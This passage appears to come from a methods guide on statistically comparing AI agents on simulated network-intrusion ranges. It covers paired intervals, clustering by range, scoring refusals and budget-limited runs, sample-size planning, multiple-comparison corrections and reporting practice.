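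The paper's bound on the difference between two models on the same chains is 16 points either way, so all three leads are compatible with zero. This bound is very cautious because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the scores except their limits. With 287 chains, an ordinary paired interval is reasonable. A difference that lies between −1 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 1, so the interval extends at most 1.96/√287, or 11.6 points, either way. Kimi-K3's lead over GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.6-Luna both exceed that. The 5-point gap in the middle remains unresolved because the published averages don't show how much the differences vary from chain to chain.

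Even 287 may overstate the number of independent units. The chains draw on 213 vulnerabilities, each appearing in about four places on average, so a model that knows one of them well has an advantage on several chains.

The single attempts don't invalidate the comparison, because an interval calculated from the spread between chains already includes the luck of each run. But single attempts can't separate that luck from how well a chain suits a model. The models also ran at different temperatures (1 for Kimi-K3, 0 for the others), and the providers offered no common seed.

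*RangeFactory* makes a second paired comparison, between network sizes. All four models had chain completion rates 9.8 to 10.6 points lower in the largest networks than in the smallest. Their agreement supports the result, but less strongly than four independent confirmations would, because all four models faced the same chains.

### Ranges as a fixed set or a sample

Running new seeds on one range doesn't add new ranges, so results from 60 layouts of one office network apply only to that kind of network. Similarly, *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) divides a fixed pool of task families in many ways and warns that the spread across those divisions doesn't measure uncertainty about new families.

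Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two agents run on ten seeds in each of six ranges. A's average lead is 6, 5, 1, 4, −1 and 3 steps on the six ranges, and its overall average is 3 steps. Within each range, the differences have a variance of 32, as in the running illustration.

| What the result should describe | Independent units | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These six ranges | 60 seeds, compared within ranges | 0.73 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
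| Other ranges of the same kind | 6 ranges | 1.06 | 0.3 to 5.7 |

To generalise to other ranges, the evaluator averages the differences within each range and calculates a t interval from the six averages. This is equivalent to clustering by range when every range has the same number of seeds. Even unlimited seeds on the same six ranges would reduce the standard error only from 1.06 to about 0.77, because A's advantage varies between ranges.

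*New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, calls these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), proposes generalized linear mixed models. Such a model fits one equation to all the runs, with a term for each agent and random terms for the difficulty of each item. It can use uneven numbers of runs and separate the variation between items from the variation within them. In tests with 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it relies on stronger assumptions. On an intrusion range it would also need a random term for how much each range favours one agent, and six ranges give little information about the size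 of that term, whatever software is used.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) treats even the tasks as fixed. It takes the difference on each task and resamples only the repeated runs within tasks, so its intervals reflect variation between runs on those tasks and don't generalise to others. On a range with fixed seeds, this method requires at least two runs per agent on each seed, and preferably many more.

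Published comparisons of agents that attack networks don't always pair runs. *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2*, from the security company Ethiack, compares the company's agent, Hackian, with competitors on realistic targets. It uses Welch's t-test, an unpaired test that allows the two agents' scores to have different variances. Hackian beat an agent based on Claude Code by 12.3 points on F1 (p = 0.02), a score that combines the share of vulnerabilities an agent finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The published figures are consistent with a test on three overall scores per agent.

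If every run covers the same targets, differences in target difficulty don't distort this analysis, because each overall score includes all of them. It is a reasonable test of which agent does better on those targets, although three runs give a poor estimate of the variance. It can't show whether the lead would hold on other targets. Averaging the three runs on each target and analysing one difference per target would address that question with the same data.

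When a difference is not statistically significant, Ethiack relies on Cohen's d (the difference divided by the run-to-run standard deviation) and treats values above 1 as meaningful. That threshold is too low with three runs per agent, because d would exceed 1 about 29% of the time even if the two agents were equally good.

### Refusals and other broken pairs

A pair can't be compared if one of its runs has no usable score. Liu and colleagues dropped 12 runs that Claude Opus 4.7 refused. If all 12 came from the 24 runs without hints (three on each of eight ranges), half of that data is missing. If those 12 runs also covered half the targets and had scored zero, Opus's average would fall from 15.0% to about 7.5%, and its rank from second to fifth of six.

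*RangeFactory* does the opposite. It reruns attempts that fail because of the infrastructure, and counts refusals, early stopping and exhausted budgets as failures.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that agents A and B are equally skilled. Both would complete 20 steps on each of ten easy seeds and 8 steps on each of ten hard ones, but B refuses to work on six of the hard seeds.

| Treatment of B's refusals | A's mean | B's mean | A minus B |
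|---|---|---|---|
| Drop B's six runs | 14.0 | 16.6 | −2.6 |
| Drop both agents' runs on those seeds | 16.6 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Score the refusals as zero | 14.0 | 11.6 | 2.4 |

Dropping only B's refused runs makes B look better when it refuses the hard seeds. Dropping both agents' runs on those seeds keeps the comparison fair, but Δ then describes only the seeds that B attempts. Scoring refusals as zero measures what each agent achieves in the form people can actually use, which is usually the right choice for assessing the risk of misuse. To measure underlying skill, the evaluator needs access to a version of B that doesn't refuse, because no formula can recover what B would have done.

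The tasks a model refuses aren't always the hardest or most dangerous. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, asked ten models to demonstrate known vulnerabilities, and security experts rated how close each demonstration would bring an attacker to a usable weapon. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk requests and 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. Dropping refusals could therefore shift a comparison in either direction.

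In the same study, provider filters and automatic switches to another model, rather than the model itself, accounted for 99.5% of the refusals recorded for closed models. Switches are a particular problem on a range because if the provider hands the run to an older model at step 15 and the scaffold carries on, the final score doesn't measure either model alone. The evaluator should record each switch and decide in advance whether it ends the run.

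Some agents make real progress before refusing. Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before it refused, and Saebo and colleagues found 12 attempts by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra that produced working results before the refusal. On a range that awards partial credit, the fairest score for a refused run is therefore the number of steps the agent completed before it stopped.

Infrastructure failures justify a rerun only if the agent didn't cause them. If an agent crashes the range by overloading a server, that counts as its own failure, and giving it another attempt would favour reckless agents. When the evaluator can't repeat a run, a worst-case calculation shows how much the missing result could change the comparison. Suppose A leads by an average of 3 steps on 18 complete pairs, and two more pairs are missing. On a 32-step range, each missing difference lies between −32 and 32, so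 the average over all 20 seeds could be anywhere from −0.5 to 5.9. The two missing pairs could therefore reverse A's lead, although such extreme values are unlikely.

### Runs that reach the budget

A run that uses up its budget still has a score, so it isn't missing data. The score is the number of steps it completed, or a failure if only full completion counts.

Speed is harder to compare, because nobody knows how long an unfinished run would have taken. Suppose two agents, A and B, each run on ten seeds with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Both finish the same five seeds, using 40 million tokens on each. B also finishes four harder seeds, using 85 million on each, and neither finishes the last one. Averaged over completed runs, A uses 40 million tokens and B uses 60 million, so A appears more efficient even though it wasn't faster on any seed.

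Counting each unfinished run at the full 100 million avoids this. A then averages 70 million tokens and B 64 million. These figures estimate how much an agent uses before it finishes or reaches the limit. The evaluator can also count the seeds on which each agent finished first. B finished first on four seeds and A on none, with ties on the other six, which gives a p-value of 0.125.

An agent that stops early is a different case, because giving up early is part of how that agent behaves. In *RangeFactory*, GPT-5.6-Luna often stopped well before the one-hour limit. It made a median of 86 tool calls in 27 minutes, compared with 138 calls in 45 minutes for Kimi-K3.

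### How many pairs to run

The number of pairs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on the variance of the differences. To have an 80% chance of a p below 0.05 (called 80% power), an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / (difference to detect)².

The running illustration has a variance of 50 on separate seeds and 32 on shared ones. The table rounds up to whole runs.

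| Difference to detect | Runs per model, separate seeds | Pairs, shared seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 16 | 11 |
| 3 steps | 44 | 28 |
| 2 steps | 99 | 63 |
| 1 step | 393 | 252 |

Detecting a three-step difference takes 88 runs in total without pairing and 56 with it. At AISI's price of $85 for a long run, that costs $7,480 or $4,760. The formula gives slightly too few runs because it treats the variance as known. Allowing for the t-test raises the number of runs per model from 44 to about 45 without pairing, and from 28 to about 30 with it. Detecting a one-step difference would cost more than most budgets allow, with or without pairing.

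Evaluators usually estimate the variance of the paired differences from a pilot, and the estimate can be badly wrong. If eight pilot pairs give a variance of 32, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 133, and the number of pairs needed to detect a three-step difference could be anywhere from 13 to 116. A cautious evaluator plans for a variance above the pilot's estimate. Testing after every pair and stopping at the first p below 0.05 isn't a safe substitute for planning the number of pairs, because repeated testing raises the probability of a false positive.

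On ordinary agent benchmarks, pairing can help more than in this illustration. With 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, *OpenGameEval* could detect a difference of 9.2 points between a typical pair of models, compared with 18.3 points without pairing. The ratio implies a correlation of about 0.75 between the two models' task averages. Averaging 16 attempts per task removes most of the sampling noise, so pairing should help less on a range with only one or two runs per seed.

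### More than two models

Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, testing each pair at 0.05 would produce at least one false winner in many experiments, and in about half of them if the tests were independent. Holm's method limits the chance of any false winner to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. To find any winner, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0033, which is impossible in a sign-flip test with fewer than ten seeds.

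Comparing five new models only with the current one takes five tests instead of 15, so each test has a less strict threshold. Another option is to tolerate a few false winners. *UserSWE* does this for its 55 pairs with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false winners to an average of 5% of the winners declared. For small samples, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method below 30 items and Romano and Wolf's from 30 upwards. Both are less strict than Holm's because they use the links between comparisons.

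An evaluator can also start with a single test of whether the models differ. The Friedman test ranks the models on each seed and checks whether some consistently rank higher. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) applies the Friedman test to ten configurations, after averaging five trials on each of 37 tasks. The test gave very strong evidence of an overall difference, but a follow-up test detected a difference in only 17 of the 45 pairs.

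Comparisons that share a model are not independent. If A is lucky on its seeds, it gains on all five rivals, so five wins may reflect the same luck. Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, examined 134 entries on a software leaderboard and found that 15.9% of all possible pairs scored within five points of each other. Treating the 8,911 pairs as independent gave an interval for that percentage less than half as wide as methods that allowed for shared entries. In an artificial case with 160 entries and a known answer, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 16% of the time.

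That problem arises when the entries stand for future agents. Huang points out that for a named set of models, a summary over all pairs is a fact about those models, and its uncertainty comes from the tasks and runs.

### What to report

Official guidance doesn't yet supply a standard format for range comparisons. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, leaves agent evaluations out of scope and refers readers to NIST and to METR, an evaluation organisation. NIST's draft, which it presents in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, does cover agents, but it deals with automated benchmarks in general. Until something more specific appears, a report on paired runs should include:

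- the definition of Δ, including the population of scenarios, the weights, the budget and the clock
- what the two runs in a pair shared, and how many seeds, ranges and repeats there were
- the unit of analysis, and whether the ranges are a fixed set or a sample
- the mean difference with its interval, and the seed correlation or the variance of the differences, so that others can plan their own comparisons
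- for full completions, all four counts and not just the two totals
- how every run ended, with the rule for refusals, reruns and missing pairs
- the number of pairs planned in advance, the number of comparisons made and any correction for them
- the difference on each seed, unless the seeds have to stay secret
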